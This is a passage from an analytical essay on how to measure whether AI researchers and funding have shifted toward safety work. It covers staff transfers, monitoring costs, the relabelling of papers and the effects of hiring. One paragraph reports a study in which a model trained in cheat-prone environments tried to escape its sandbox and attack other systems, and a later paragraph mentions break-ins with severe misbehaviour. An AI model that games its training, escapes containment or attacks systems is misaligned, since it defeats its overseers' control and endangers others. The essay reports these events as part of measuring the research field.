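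Both estimates predate the events of 2026. The most recent evidence of movement comes from Anthropic, which has transferred dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is transferring more than 100 other employees. These numbers can't be converted to a share without the size of its whole research staff. Management initiated the transfers, so they can change what people work on even if none of those people has become more concerned.

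Funding is the hardest of the three to measure. Charities and governments often publish their grants, but a total of those grants would leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Even the companies would find that spending hard to classify. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it. If running its models cost $50 million, monitoring them would cost another $10 million. An accountant could call this safety spending, but it would pay mostly for routine checks and very little for research.

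### Relabelling

Broad definitions make it easy to inflate these figures. Suppose researchers publish 10,000 AI papers in a year, and 200 of them (2%) are about preventing serious harm and use the phrase "AI safety" in their abstracts. The next year they publish the same mix of work, but 300 papers on making image recognition more reliable also include the phrase. A search for it now finds 500 papers (5%), although nobody has changed projects.

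Researchers can honestly label work on reliability as safety research. A more reliable image classifier can prevent a car crash, so it makes sense to call it safer. But counting this work gives the wrong answer about whether researchers have turned to risks such as loss of control. Researchers also have more reason to use the label when funders offer money for safety or when colleagues admire it.

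Staff figures have the same problem. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Much of their work, such as restricting access to sensitive systems, would be sensible at any large software company. A count of everyone working on "safety and security" would have jumped that spring and fallen by early summer, when most teams returned to their previous work.

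Anthropic's 14-day waiting period could create a new incentive to relabel projects, because staff can still use the new model during that time for safety, alignment and security research. For example, a project that trains models to follow complicated instructions more accurately might make them both easier to control and more useful to customers, so its manager would have a good reason to classify it as alignment research.

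To avoid counting relabelled work as safety research, evaluators could use the same definition every year and have readers classify papers by their methods and results, with the title and any mention of safety removed. They could also ask staff what they did last month instead of which team they belong to. These checks would correct only part of the error, because companies also do safety research they never publish. Leaving out that research could make the measured share of safety papers too low, and it isn't clear whether this error is larger than the overcount from relabelling.

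### Other reasons for a shift

Even a real increase in safety research wouldn't show that pledges caused it. A new funder can create jobs in a subject researchers already wanted to study, and more capable models make new experiments possible. In 2026 Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where models could cheat, and found that in simulations the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. A researcher might choose such an experiment simply because the results are interesting and nobody could have obtained them from an older model.

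Incidents and laws also create safety work. After the summer's break-ins, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not predicted such severe misbehaviour, and it added new tests. California and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, so someone has to write those plans and run the tests they describe. Engineers assigned to this work may never have signed a pledge or taken an ethics course.

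Hiring can change what a field works on even if no existing researcher switches projects. Suppose 20 of a field's 1,000 researchers work on safety, and employers then hire 30 graduates to do the same. The share rises from 2% to almost 5%, though none of the original 1,000 has switched. Pledges might still have helped, for instance by persuading students that safety is a respectable career, but counting staff doesn't show how much of the increase came from pledges and how much from well-paid vacancies.

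Evaluators could use the July letter to track individuals instead of totals. The letter's website lists many signers' names, employers and job titles, so evaluators could compare how these signers' work changes after July 2026 with how the work of similar non-signers changes. They would need the companies' help, because a job title such as "member of technical staff" doesn't show what someone works on.
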